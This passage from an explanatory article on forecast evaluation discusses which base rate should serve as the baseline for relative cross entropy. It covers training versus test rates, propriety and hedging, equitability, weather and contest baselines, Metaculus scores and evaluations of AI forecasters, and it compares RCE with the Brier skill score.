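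The scoring code that the 2020 organisers published on the challenge website used the test rate instead. Jovan Jeromela examined the code in the diploma thesis *Context-Based Tweet Engagement Prediction* and found that it computed the naive predictor's constant from the outcomes of the cases being scored. According to a statement on the competition's forum, the organisers scored submissions with the same code. When Jeromela asked about this by email, Gabriele Sottocornola, a co-author of the 2020 paper, confirmed that using the test rate was an oversight. Jeromela remarks that such a baseline is "not that easy to beat", because it draws on test labels that no entrant could see.

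The oversight probably made little difference to the scores. The team that submitted constant forecasts got similar results on its own test data and on the leaderboard, which suggests that the rates barely changed between the training week and the week after.

Other researchers use the test rate deliberately. In *MTL-MHOL*, Tejera Vicente, Hagen and colleagues (2026) predicted whether people who saw an advertisement or visited a website would buy something or take another desired action. Their baseline always forecasts the average outcome of the evaluation sample. With data from the advertising company Criteo, they trained on 25 days, tested on the following day, and then moved both windows forward by a day, so each test day had its own baseline. Ferrer and Ramos's reason for using the test rate is that it is the best forecast that ignores the inputs.

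### The gap between the two baselines

Let p be the test rate and r the training rate. Adding and subtracting the entropy H(p) splits the average log loss of a constant forecast of r into two parts:

CE of the training-rate baseline = H(p) + KL(p, r).

The first part is the loss of a baseline that uses the test rate. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two rates are equal and positive otherwise, so the training-rate baseline is easier to beat than the test-rate baseline whenever the rates differ. Every other proper score splits the same way, with its own entropy and divergence.

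Suppose the training rate in the example had been 30% instead of 20%, while the model's forecasts and the test outcomes stayed the same. The naive loss would be 0.526 nats, with 0.500 from entropy and 0.026 from divergence. The model's loss would still be 0.450, so its RCE would rise from 10.1% to 14.5%. A constant forecast of 20% would score 4.9%, even though it contains no information about any individual case.

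| Training rate | Naive loss (nats) | RCE of the model | RCE of a constant 20% forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.640 | 29.7% | 21.8% |
| 10% | 0.545 | 17.5% | 8.2% |
| 20% | 0.500 | 10.1% | 0.0% |
| 30% | 0.526 | 14.5% | 4.9% |
| 40% | 0.592 | 24.0% | 15.5% |
| 50% | 0.693 | 35.1% | 27.8% |

Small differences between the two rates hardly change the score. If the training rate were 21%, the model would score 10.2%. When the rates are close, the divergence is roughly (p − r)² / (2p(1 − p)), so doubling the gap roughly quadruples the bonus. A gap of a few percentage points matters more for rare events, because p(1 − p) is smaller. If the event occurs in 4% of the training cases and 2% of the test cases, a constant forecast of 2% scores 6.1% against the training rate.

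That is large compared with some published scores. For one customer of a marketing company, Tejera Vicente and colleagues removed very short website visits and took a random sample of the rest. The share of visits that led to a conversion was 1.75% in the full data and 3.13% in the data they used. Their best model of the standard design scored 4.6% and logistic regression scored 2.1%, both against the test average. If they had taken the baseline from the full data, a constant forecast of 3.13% would have scored about 3.1% on data with that rate, which is higher than logistic regression's score against the test average.

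The training rate can be biased in the same way as the model. In the Criteo data, a purchase may follow an advertisement by several days. Modellers who wait for final labels learn about recent buyers sooner than about recent non-buyers, so their training data contain too many buyers. Tejera Vicente and colleagues found that a simple neural network trained this way missed the overall rate of 4.9% by an average of 3.4 percentage points. Shifting all its forecasts by a constant on the log-odds scale raised its RCE from 28.9% to 36.7%. Because the baseline was the test rate, the original RCE included the full penalty for getting the overall rate wrong. A baseline taken from the same training data would probably have been too high as well, which would have hidden part of the error.

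The choice of baseline can't change how models rank on one kind of event in one test set, but it can change their ranking when the evaluator averages several RCEs, as the challenge organisers did. For example, a higher naive loss for replies would shrink the differences between models' reply RCEs, so those differences would affect the average less.

### Baselines and hedging

The argument for fixing the baseline in advance is that it keeps the skill score proper, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. Jolliffe and Stephenson, in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* (2008), consider the Brier skill score with the base rate as the reference. If the rate comes from data other than the test data, they treat the reference score as a constant, so the skill score is proper. But evaluators usually estimate the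 rate from the test outcomes, and then the skill score is proper only in the limit of a very large sample.

Two forecasts are enough to show the problem for RCE. Suppose a forecaster believes that two independent events each have a 20% chance of happening, and the evaluator uses the test rate as the baseline. If neither or both happen, the test rate is 0% or 100%, so the naive loss is zero and the score is undefined. The score is defined only if exactly one event happens, which has a probability of 32%, and each event is then equally likely to be the one that happened. A forecaster who cares only about the score should therefore forecast 50% for both, which gives an RCE of zero, while the honest forecast of 20% for both gives −32.2%.

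A constant forecast chosen in advance doesn't solve this, because its loss still depends on the outcomes. If the baseline is a training rate of 20%, the divisor is smallest when neither event happens. That is also the most likely result, so the forecaster gains by shifting the forecasts towards it, as in the earlier single-forecast case. Jolliffe and Stephenson's argument applies only if the divisor itself is fixed. They use the base rate's long-run score, which for log loss is the entropy of the training rate.

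| Divisor | Best forecast for each event | Expected RCE of that forecast | Expected RCE of an honest 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of the test rate | 50% | 0.0% (when defined) | −32.2% (when defined) |
| Loss of a constant 20% forecast | 6.2% | 25.1% | 0.0% |
| Entropy of the 20% training rate | 20% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Twitter's written definition corresponds to the second row and its 2020 scoring code to the first, so neither version of RCE is strictly proper.

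The incentive to hedge fades quickly as the number of forecasts grows. Murphy found that a Brier skill score could encourage considerable hedging when computed for individual forecasts, but generally only modest hedging when computed for a whole collection. He judged the collection score approximately strictly proper for 100 or more forecasts.

RCE behaves similarly. If a forecaster believed that each of 100 independent events had a 20% chance, the best constant forecast would be about 19.5% under either the test-rate or the training-rate baseline. With the test rate, forecasting 19.5% instead of 20% would raise the expected RCE by only slightly more than 0.01 percentage points. Hedging is therefore a reason for caution when someone ranks or pays human forecasters on a few questions, but a weak reason to prefer the training rate when a model has thousands of test cases.

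A fixed divisor also inflates every score when the test data are easier to predict than the training data. If the training rate is 30% and the test rate is 20%, the divisor is the entropy of the training rate, 0.611 nats. A constant forecast of 30% has a loss of only 0.526 nats on the test data, so it would score 13.9% for repeating the training rate, and the model would score 26.4%.

Another way to remove the incentive is to report the difference between the losses without dividing, as some meteorologists do. Waghmare and Ziegel note that adding a term that depends only on the outcomes doesn't change which forecast is best. The naive loss is such a term, whichever rate it uses, so subtracting the model's loss from it gives a proper score. But the result is no longer a percentage of the possible gain.

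### Why skill has no unique zero

Meteorologists call a score *equitable* if it has the same expected value for every forecaster who knows nothing about individual cases, whether they repeat one probability or draw probabilities at random. An equitable score would avoid the choice of baseline, because it could give all these forecasters zero. Jolliffe and Stephenson proved that no proper score can be equitable if it is *additive*, meaning that it is an average of separate losses for each forecast. Log loss and the Brier score are both additive.

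The proof compares two conditions. Let S₁(f) be the loss from forecasting f when the event happens, and S₀(f) the loss when it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the probability is q expects a loss of

(1 − q) S₀(f) + q S₁(f).

If the score is proper, the expected score is lowest at f = q, so its slope there is zero. Rearranging gives S₀′(f) / S₁′(f) = −f / (1 − f), where the prime marks a slope. This holds for every f, because the forecaster could hold any belief.

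For an equitable score, every constant forecast must have the same average loss in the long run. If the event's base rate is p, then (1 − p) S₀(f) + p S₁(f) must not change with f, which requires S₀′(f) / S₁′(f) = −p / (1 − p). This ratio is the same for every f, but propriety requires a ratio that changes with f, so no score can be both equitable and proper.

For log loss the slopes are 1/(1 − f) and −1/f, and their ratio is −f/(1 − f), as it must be for a proper score. The absolute difference between forecast and outcome has slopes of 1 and −1, so its ratio is always −1. This improper score is equitable only when the base rate is exactly 50%.

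In the example, a constant forecast of 30%, a constant forecast of 50% and the model's own forecasts in random order all lack information about individual cases, yet their RCEs against the test rate range from −5.1% to −38.5%. An evaluator could use any of them as the zero point, and the model's skill score would be different for each.

The theorem doesn't cover skill scores whose divisor depends on all the test outcomes, because these are not additive. Jolliffe and Stephenson suspect that the two properties are incompatible there too, but leave the proof to further research. Specialists have been confused about whether such scores are proper. In an earlier talk, *Incompatibility of equitability and propriety for the Brier score*, Jolliffe and Stephenson called the Brier skill score strictly proper without the large-sample condition. In their later paper, they reject a 2004 claim by the meteorologist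 Simon Mason that the score is proper, and so do Gneiting and Raftery.

Mason proposed a different zero point, so that forecasts without skill would not get negative expected scores. His reference depends on the forecasts being judged. Jolliffe and Stephenson object that a positive score then no longer implies skill. They consider propriety more important than equitability, so they would give up equitability when scoring probability forecasts. They suggest asking whether a forecaster beats the best possible unskilled forecast, or dropping the word "skill" and comparing the forecasters' scores directly.

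For log loss, their suggestion implies using the test rate. Log loss is a convex function of the forecast, so replacing a set of random forecasts with their average never increases the expected loss. The best unskilled forecast is therefore a constant, and the best constant on a given test set is the test rate. Although Jolliffe and Stephenson's point about incentives favours a reference fixed in advance, their advice on judging skill supports the baseline that Ferrer and Ramos recommend.

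### Which rate to report

The test rate is the better baseline for finding out whether a model can tell cases apart, since no constant forecast can score above zero against it. It also suits comparisons between papers, because it doesn't depend on how each team sampled its training data.

The training rate is better for deciding whether a model was worth using. Nobody knows the test rate before the outcomes arrive, so the realistic alternative to the model was a constant based on past data. Suppose the training rate is 30%, the test rate is 20%, and a model has a loss of 0.510 nats. Its RCE is 3.1% against the training rate and −1.9% against the test rate. Using the model was therefore better than repeating the training rate. The negative score means only that the model had a higher loss than a constant forecast of 20%, which no one could have known to choose in advance.

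Sometimes neither rate matches the setting where people will use the model. A medical test set may contain a far higher share of patients with a disease than a clinic would see. Ferrer and Ramos suggest replacing the test rate with a *target rate*, the rate expected in use, in both the model's loss and the baseline. In the example, the model's average loss is 1.138 nats on events and 0.278 on non-events. With a target rate of 30%, its weighted loss is 0.3 × 1.138 + 0.7 × 0.278 = 0.536. The baseline's loss is H(0.3), or 0.611, so the RCE is 12.3%. A constant 20% forecast would score −4.6%, because the baseline is again the best possible constant. The calculation assumes that the model's forecasts for events would have the same distribution in the new setting, and likewise for non-events.

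A report should state the training rate and the test rate, and say which of them the baseline used. Readers can then convert one version of RCE into the other without access to the data:

1 − RCE(test)/100 = (1 − RCE(training)/100) × (H(p) + KL(p, r)) / H(p).

If a paper reports an RCE of 14.5% against a training rate of 30%, and the test rate is 20%, the naive predictor's cross entropy on the test set is 0.526 nats with the training rate and 0.500 with the test rate. The RCE against the test rate is therefore 1 − 0.855 × 0.526 / 0.500, or 10.1%. To correct an average over several test periods or types of event, readers need both rates and the RCE for each one, because the correction differs between them.

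## What serves as the baseline in weather forecasting and forecasting contests?

Weather services and forecasting contests usually have no training set, so their evaluators must get a base rate elsewhere. A weather service can use decades of records, but a contest may ask about an event with no long record, such as whether a particular company will file for a stock market listing by March.

### Climatology and persistence

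Meteorologists most often use climatology as the baseline, and the US Climate Prediction Center's *Skill Score Explanation* gives the 30-year average as a common standard. The average has to fit the place and the season. Northern Vermont University's *The "Climatology" Technique* uses the example of Los Angeles, where it might rain on only 1 summer day in 100. Someone who forecast "no rain" every day in July and August would be right about 99% of the time without knowing anything about the particular day.

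A base rate from the wrong period can give a high score to a forecast with no skill. If an evaluator judged those summer forecasts against a year-round rate of 10%, the reference forecast's loss would be 0.127 nats per day. A constant 1% forecast's loss would be only 0.056, giving it an RCE of 56%.

CAWCR's *Forecast Verification*, a guide hosted by an Australian research centre, lists two other unskilled references, random chance and *persistence*. A persistence forecast repeats the latest observation, so it predicts that tomorrow's temperature will be the same as today's. For a yes-or-no event such as rain, this means forecasting 100% after a rainy day and 0% after a dry one. The log loss becomes infinite the first time the weather changes, so any model that never forecasts 0% or 100% would beat this reference.

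A forecaster can use the historical frequency of rain after wet days and after dry days. Suppose it rains on 30% of days in a town, and on 50% of the days that follow a rainy one. Then it rains on about 21% of the days that follow a dry one. Forecasting 50% or 21%, depending on the previous day, gives a log loss of 0.572 nats. The climatology forecast, a constant 30%, gives 0.611, so the RCE against climatology is 6.4%.

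Yesterday's weather becomes less useful for predicting days further ahead, and climatology eventually becomes hard to beat. According to the review *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026), AI models built for ordinary weather forecasting often do worse than climatology beyond about 10 days. In 2021, the World Meteorological Organization ran a contest for forecasts three to six weeks ahead, comparing entries with climatology and a recalibrated forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Progress was modest, and the review concludes that new methods need to be compared with strong, bias-corrected physics-based forecasts.

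### Pooling places with different climates

Using a single base rate for several places as the baseline can also give a positive score to a forecaster with no skill. Suppose it rains on 10% of days in one town and 50% in another, and the test data contain equally many days from each, so the pooled base rate is 30%. A forecaster who always says 10% in the first town and 50% in the second would score better than this baseline without knowing anything about any particular day.

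| Forecast | Log loss (nats) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled rate of 30% in both towns | 0.611 | 0.210 |
| Each town's own rate | 0.509 | 0.170 |
| Skill score of the town rates | 16.7% | 19.0% |

Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, showed how large this effect can become. They imagined two islands where weather forecasting is impossible. Each island's daily temperatures were random draws from a bell curve, with an average above zero on one island and equally far below zero on the other. The event to forecast was a temperature above zero. For each of 40,000 simulated days, they made 100 further draws from the island's own curve and used the share above zero as the forecast probability.

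Every forecast was only a sample from the local climate, so the skill should have been zero. But the Brier skill score against the pooled rate was positive, and it rose as the islands' climates moved apart. If the islands' averages are one standard deviation above and below zero, the event happens on 84% of days on one island and 16% on the other. Forecasting those two rates gives a Brier skill score of 0.47 against the pooled 50%, and an RCE of 36.9%. Hamill and Juras add that the effect hides real differences between models, because good and mediocre forecasts both look nearly perfect when the climates are very far apart.

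They found a similar gap in real forecasts of more than 5 mm of rain in a day across the contiguous United States, for January and February from 1979 to 2003. The score was about 0.415 with all locations pooled, but about 0.28 when they sorted the locations into six climate groups, scored each group and averaged the results. These figures are equitable threat scores, which apply to yes-or-no forecasts, so they don't show how much an RCE would have changed. Part of the gap arose because places with frequent rain had higher scores and more weight in the pooled calculation.

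An evaluator can fix this in two ways, both of which use each place's own rate as the reference. Suppose a forecaster's log loss equals that of the local rate in the drier town but is a fifth lower than that of the local rate in the wetter one.

| Calculation | RCE |
|---|---|
| Average loss in both towns, against the pooled 30% | 28.0% |
| Average loss in both towns, against each town's own rate | 13.6% |
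| Separate RCE for each town, then averaged (0% and 20%) | 10.0% |

The second result is higher than the third because the wetter town accounts for about two thirds of the reference loss. Hamill and Juras note this unequal weighting and suggest the third calculation for anyone who wants places to count equally. But a few bad forecasts in a place with little data or very rare events can distort its average. When there are enough forecasts, Hamill and Juras prefer to report each climate separately.

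Another solution is to redefine the event so that it is equally common everywhere. For example, the evaluator can ask whether the temperature will be in the top fifth of local records for that time of year, rather than whether it will exceed 20°C. ECMWF's AI Weather Quest, a live contest that began in 2025, uses such categories. Entrants give probabilities for five equally likely ranges of temperature, pressure and rainfall, and the reference gives each range a probability of 20% (*AIFS-SUBS*, 2026). The contest uses the ranked probability skill score, which extends the Brier skill score to ordered categories. For extreme heat and cold, *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (2026) uses the top and bottom twentieths of the local range, with a constant 5% as the reference.

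Whether knowledge of the local climate should count as skill depends on the purpose. Anyone can look up a town's usual rainfall, so a weather service should get no credit for knowing it. People may not know which ads attract more clicks until a model is trained to predict this, so a pooled base rate is a fairer reference for an advertising model. Hamill and Juras recommend scoring a forecast that the evaluator considers unskilled and checking that the result is zero, which works in either case.

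### Metaculus's baseline score

Metaculus, a website where people and AI systems forecast public events, avoids historical rates altogether in its *baseline score*. The reference gives the same probability to every possible answer, which means 50% for a yes-or-no question. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the score for such a question is

baseline score = 100 × (ln p − ln 0.5) / ln 2,

where p is the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened.

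The average of −ln p over a set of questions is the forecaster's log loss, CE, and −ln 0.5 equals ln 2. The average baseline score is therefore

100 × (ln 2 − CE) / ln 2,

which is exactly RCE with a constant 50% forecast as the naive predictor.

In the worked example, the model's 10% forecasts score +84.8 for each of the 63 non-events and −232.2 for each of the 7 events. Its 60% forecasts score +26.3 for each of the 13 events and −32.2 for each of the 17 non-events. The average score is 35.1, the same as the model's RCE against 50%.

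Averaging percentages case by case was misleading when the reference forecast was 20%. A 50% reference forecast loses ln 2 whatever happens, so averaging the percentages gives the same result as calculating one percentage from the average losses. The score is also proper because the divisor is fixed.

The flat reference is weak when most questions resolve the same way. A constant 20% forecast would score 27.8 in the example, so the model gained only 7.3 of its 35.1 points by distinguishing between cases. Those 7.3 points are 10.1% of the 72.2 points available above the base-rate score, which matches the original RCE. Metaculus acknowledges that the flat reference is "pretty easy to beat", and says it wants a score that users can reliably raise with time, effort and skill. The average baseline score on yes-or-no questions was +13 as of November 2023. A constant 29% forecast would score the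 same on a set of questions where 29% resolved "yes".

The average scores that Metaculus publishes equal an RCE exactly only for *spot* scores, which rate forecasts at one chosen moment. Normally, Metaculus averages a forecaster's score over the whole time that a question is open, and counts the score as zero before the first forecast. For questions with a numerical answer, such as a company's sales, Metaculus divides the score by a constant chosen to bring the average close to that of yes-or-no questions. The highest possible score on these numerical questions is 183, so a score of 100 does not mean a perfect forecast.

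### Other forecasters as the reference

Metaculus's *peer score* uses the other participants as the baseline. It is 100 times the average difference between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's on the same question. The log score is ln p, where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so the peer score compares p with the geometric mean of the other forecasters' probabilities. The peer scores on each question add up to zero.

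If an outcome surprises everyone, everyone's log score falls, but the differences between the scores need not change. The peer score is based on these differences, so it can account for difficult questions without a base rate. However, its zero point depends on who else takes part. If the naive predictor were the only rival in the worked example, the model would have an average peer score of +5.1. If the only rival had forecast 10% and 43.3%, the observed frequencies in the two groups, the model's score would be −1.7. The model's forecasts and RCE would be the same in both contests.

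Peer scores also don't divide by the reference's loss, so on yes-or-no questions one point is a hundredth of a nat.

Metaculus uses this kind of score to compare a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots averaged −20.03 points against the professionals. On a yes-or-no question, that would mean assigning about 18% less probability to the actual outcome than the professionals did. In spring 2026, Metaculus reported −1.25 points over 99 shared questions, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December 2026, reported the latest gap as −0.26 points, too small to distinguish from a tie.

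These figures show that the bots have almost caught up with the professionals, but they don't show how far either team is ahead of a base-rate forecast. Metaculus uses a different zero point on its public leaderboard for individual models, where it sets the score of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to zero and calls the choice arbitrary.

### Evaluations of AI forecasters

Recent tests of language models have used base rates, 50% forecasts and market prices as references, and a model can beat one of these but not another. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six models the text of 3,000 resolved questions from Polymarket, a website where traders bet on events, with no news or web search. About half of the questions resolved on or after 30 June 2025, and forecasting the base rate of this group for every question in it gave a Brier score of 0.216. The four Claude models,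 made by Anthropic, scored between 0.183 and 0.192 on the same questions, and the smallest model, Qwen2.5 7B, scored 0.234.

Qwen2.5 7B lost to the base rate but would have beaten a constant 50% forecast, which always has a Brier score of 0.25. Li and colleagues call the Claude models' advantage over the base rate statistically significant but "practically marginal". They treat the later questions as coming after the models' training data ended, but they list later end dates for three of the four Claude models, so those three may have seen some of the answers. The fourth, Claude Opus 4.1, had the best score.

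*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five models on 300 questions from another prediction market, Kalshi. The questions resolved in October and November 2025, and 40% resolved "yes". Only Claude Opus 4.5 had a positive Brier skill score against that base rate, at 0.057. The other four ranged from −0.407 to −0.799. Using a 50% forecast as the reference would barely raise their scores, since forecasting 40% on every question gives a Brier score of 0.24 and forecasting 50% gives 0.25.

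The lowest score, GPT-5.2's, probably reflects a misunderstanding. Nel asked each model for its answer and its confidence that the correct answer was "yes". GPT-5.2 gave a number above 50% for 299 of the 300 questions, yet its answers were right 65% of the time, which would be impossible if it had answered "yes" nearly every time. It seems to have instead reported its confidence in whichever answer it chose. If so, Nel's reported error rates at each confidence level imply a Brier score of roughly 0.25, close to the base rate's 0.24 and far better than the published 0.433. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave numbers above 50% for 257 questions and may have made the same mistake on some of them.

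A market price is a much harder baseline to beat, because it already reflects what traders know about each question. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system that is given the market price before it makes its forecast. On a set of market questions from ForecastBench, a public test of AI and human forecasters, the system had a Brier score of 0.075, compared with 0.096 for the price alone. The best language-model forecaster in an earlier study was also given the price but scored 0.109, so it would have done better by copying the price.

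The table converts the Brier scores into skill scores. The rows from different studies can't be ranked against each other, because the questions differ.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Skill against 50% | Skill against the base rate | Skill against the market price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Li and colleagues) | 0.183 | 26.8% | 15.3% | – |
| Qwen2.5 7B (Li and colleagues) | 0.234 | 6.4% | −8.3% | – |
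| Claude Opus 4.5 (Nel) | 0.227 | 9.2% | 5.7% | – |
| Best earlier language model (*AIA Forecaster*) | 0.109 | 56.4% | – | −13.5% |
| AIA Forecaster | 0.075 | 70.0% | – | 21.9% |

The AIA system's lead of 0.021 over the price is large for this kind of comparison. *Foresight Arena* (2026) estimates that the possible gain over a well-calibrated market is only about 0.01 to 0.03. The test was also retrospective, so the system could have found later information in its web searches. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review by Metaculus, notes that the AIA team detected such leaks in 1.65% of search results.

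A Metaculus baseline score can be converted to an ordinary RCE if the base rate is known. The forecasting company Mantic fine-tuned an open OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, and tested it on Metaculus questions from the second quarter of 2025. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* reports that the model's baseline score rose from 38.6 to 45.8. It also mentions a constant forecast of 18.8% as a second reference. If 18.8% of the test questions resolved "yes", that constant forecast would score 30.3, and the model's RCE against the base rate would have risen from 11.9% to 22.3%. Fine-tuning would then show a larger gain on the RCE scale than on the baseline score, though both RCE values are lower than the corresponding baseline scores.

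ForecastBench compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Its organisers adjust Brier scores for the difficulty of each question. For market questions, they estimate difficulty from the market price's Brier score, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* Epoch AI, a research group, displays the results on a scale where an uninformed guess gets 50% and a perfect forecaster gets 100%. Reading 60% on that scale as a skill score would greatly overestimate the forecaster.

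In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, Cassi AI's, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relied on extrapolation.

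*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the same leaderboard as it stood on 11 August 2026, used the market price as the reference. It found that 442 forecasters had scored worse than the price they were given. After a correction for testing 527 forecasters at once, none had beaten it. Cassi AI's system and the superforecaster median came closest, so they could be level with each other even though neither had shown an advantage over the market.

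## How does it compare with the Brier skill score and with ranking measures?

Waghmare and Ziegel note that Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, uses the Brier score, while Metaculus uses log loss. The skill scores built on them, the Brier skill score and relative cross entropy, are usually similar, but a model can beat the base rate on one and not the other.

The *Brier skill score* (BSS) is

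BSS = 1 − (Brier score of the model / Brier score of the reference forecast).

A constant forecast of the test base rate p has a Brier score of p(1 − p), which is 0.160 in the worked example. The model's Brier score is 0.145, so its BSS is 1 − 0.145/0.160, or 9.4%. Its RCE is 10.1%.

The BSS is a form of R², the statistic usually reported with a regression. R² is one minus the ratio of the summed squared prediction errors to the summed squared distances of the outcomes from their average. With outcomes coded 1 and 0, the average in the example is 0.2 and the squared distances from it add up to 16. The model's squared errors add up to 14.5, so R² is 1 − 14.5/16, the same 9.4% as the BSS. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) point out this equivalence in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* and give two other names for the BSS, the *scaled Brier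 score* and the *index of prediction accuracy*.

Some measures closely related to the BSS give different values. *Risk prediction for individual patients*, a medical paper, describes the scaled Brier score as similar to Pearson's R², the squared correlation between forecasts and outcomes. In the example, the squared correlation is 14.6%. Stretching or shifting all the forecasts doesn't change their correlation with the outcomes, so this measure doesn't penalize the model for forecasting 60% when the event happened 43% of the time. The paper's formula for the scaled Brier score appears to use the average forecast where other authors use the observed base rate. The model's forecasts average 25%, so that formula would give a score of 22.7%.

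### When the two skill scores disagree

Suppose the model had forecast 1% instead of 10% for the 70 low-risk cases, and the event had still occurred in 7 of them. The BSS would fall from 9.4% to 5.8% and the RCE from 10.1% to −10.1%, so the model would still do better than the base-rate forecast on the Brier score but worse on log loss.

| Forecast for the 70 low-risk cases | BSS | RCE |
|---|---|---|
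| 10% | 9.4% | 10.1% |
| 5% | 8.3% | 7.2% |
| 1% | 5.8% | −10.1% |
| 0.1% | 5.1% | −41.2% |
| 0% | 5.0% | minus infinity |

The 7 events in this group cause the difference. At a forecast of 10%, each has a squared error of 0.81, and squared error can never exceed 1. Lowering the forecast to 1% adds 1.19 to the total squared error for the 7 events and subtracts 0.62 for the 63 non-events. The net increase of 0.57 is only 3.5% of the base-rate forecast's total of 16. Log loss has no maximum, and the same change doubles it for each event, from 2.303 to 4.605 nats. This adds 16.1 nats for the 7 events and subtracts 6.0 for the non-events, a net increase of 10.1 nats, or 20% of the base-rate forecast's total.

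The scores can also disagree in the other direction. If the model kept its 10% forecasts but raised the 60% ones to 73%, its RCE would be 1.9% and its BSS would be −1.9%. Compared with forecasting the base rate, the 73% forecasts would lower BSS by 6.3 percentage points but RCE by only 3.3. The accurate 10% forecasts would raise BSS by 4.4 points and RCE by 5.1.

This pattern follows from the formulas in MacKay. If a forecast misses the correct probability p by a small amount d, the expected Brier score rises by d², whatever p is. The expected log loss rises by about d²/(2p(1 − p)), which is 2d² when p is 50% and about 50d² when p is 1%. Unlike the Brier score, log loss therefore penalizes a small error about 25 times as much when p is 1% as when p is 50%.

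Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, describes the Brier score's penalty for slightly wrong forecasts as almost non-existent. Hoessly added 10 percentage points to every correct forecast in two sets of simulated medical data. The median Brier score rose by 0.01 in both, from 0.168 to 0.178 and from 0.054 to 0.064, as expected from the formula.

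For rare events, the Brier score can barely penalize errors that would matter a lot to some users. Suppose an event has a 0.1% chance of happening in every case, and a forecaster always says 0.01%. The forecast is ten times too low, but its expected BSS would be about −0.08%, compared with an RCE of about −17.7%.

Which errors matter depends on the decisions people base on the forecasts. Ferrer and Ramos show that the Brier score and log loss both average the costs of such decisions over many users, such as the road authorities in the earlier example. The Brier score gives equal weight to every probability threshold at which a user might act, while log loss gives a 1% threshold about 25 times the weight of a 50% threshold.

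The altered model, with its 1% forecasts, would harm one of these authorities and help another. The authority that pays £50 a night would spend £5,000 if it followed the base rate. If it followed the altered model, it would grit on only 30 nights for £1,500, but lose £7,000 on the 7 icy nights it left untreated. The authority that pays £300 a night would still save £4,000. The RCE is negative because log loss gives more weight to users like the first authority.

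The two skill scores have also differed on real forecasts. In *Predicting Failures of Point Forecasts*, Hallerberg, Bröcker and colleagues (2011) tried to predict when a five-day temperature forecast for London's Heathrow airport would be badly wrong. For each of 1,814 days, they had a main forecast and 51 other runs of a weather model, nearly all from slightly altered starting conditions. They used the share of runs that differed from the main forecast by at least a given amount as the probability of an error that large, and computed both skill scores against the observed frequency of such errors.

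Both scores rose as the size of the error increased from 0 to 3°C. Beyond 3°C, the BSS stayed roughly level, while the skill score based on log loss kept rising until about 6°C. Someone who looked only at the BSS would have concluded that errors of 6°C were no easier to predict than errors of 3°C. There were too few cases with larger errors to say much about either score.

### The case for log loss

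One argument for log loss is that it is *local*, meaning that it depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. MacKay contrasts this with the Brier score using an imaginary football match between Brazil and Ghana. One forecaster gives Brazil a 50% chance of winning, a draw 30% and Ghana 20%. Another gives them 55%, 45% and 0%. If Brazil wins, the second forecaster has the better log loss, but the first has the better Brier score (0.19 against 0.20), because the Brier score also depends on how each forecaster divided the remaining probability between a draw and a Ghana win.

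Wheatcroft (2019), in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*, objects to this. A home win is almost no evidence of how likely a draw or an away win was, so he thinks a score shouldn't depend on the probabilities of results that didn't happen. Du makes a similar case, mainly for forecasts of continuous quantities such as temperature, where log loss is essentially the only score that is both local and proper. But MacKay notes that the problem doesn't arise when there are only two possible outcomes, because the probability of the event determines the probability of the non-event. Locality is therefore no reason to prefer RCE to the BSS for yes-or-no forecasts.

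Two other arguments for log loss still apply to yes-or-no forecasts. Log loss has a direct meaning in bits, and according to MacKay, it is the only score that gives the same result whether someone scores several independent events separately or together.

Wheatcroft also tested how reliably each score identifies the better of two forecasters. He converted bookmakers' odds on 39,343 matches into probabilities of a home win, a draw and an away win. For each simulated match, he picked one of these sets at random as the true probabilities and drew a result from them. A perfect forecaster gave the true probabilities. An imperfect forecaster gave the probabilities from another match, picked at random from those whose average difference from the true probabilities, across the three results, was within a set limit. He used limits of 1, 2.5, 5 and 10 percentage points. He then compared the two forecasters'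 average scores over different numbers of matches.

The perfect forecaster had the better average more often under log loss than under the Brier score. The advantage was clearest with the limits of 1 and 2.5 points, particularly over many matches. It was less clear with the limits of 5 and 10 points, but log loss still tended to do significantly better.

A simpler experiment in the same paper shows one way this can happen. In one of its five match-ups, the imperfect forecaster sometimes called a home win certain when its true probability was 90%. The first draw in such a match gave this forecaster an infinite log loss, which settled the comparison. Under the Brier score, the forecaster could recover from a single draw by gaining a little on each home win, if there were more than 20 matches.

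Probability theory predicts an advantage for log loss in this kind of test, because the forecaster with the lower log loss gave the results a higher joint probability. If the two forecasters are equally likely to be the perfect one, no other rule picks the right one more often. But real forecasters are never perfect, and Wheatcroft left most of the work on comparing imperfect ones for later. In the altered example, neither the model nor the base rate gives the correct probabilities, so his result is not a reason to trust the negative RCE over the positive BSS.

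### The case for the Brier score

The main argument for the Brier score is that one confident mistake can't dominate the result. Ferrer and Ramos call it "more forgiving of extremely incorrect posteriors", where posteriors are forecast probabilities. If the original model had forecast 0% for one of the 7 low-risk events, its BSS would have fallen only from 9.4% to 8.2%, while its RCE could have been from 0.9% to −40.5%, depending on the clipping limit. *RCProb* (2026), a paper on extracting readable rules from machine-learning models, reports the Brier score alongside log loss partly because the Brier score doesn't depend on clipping.

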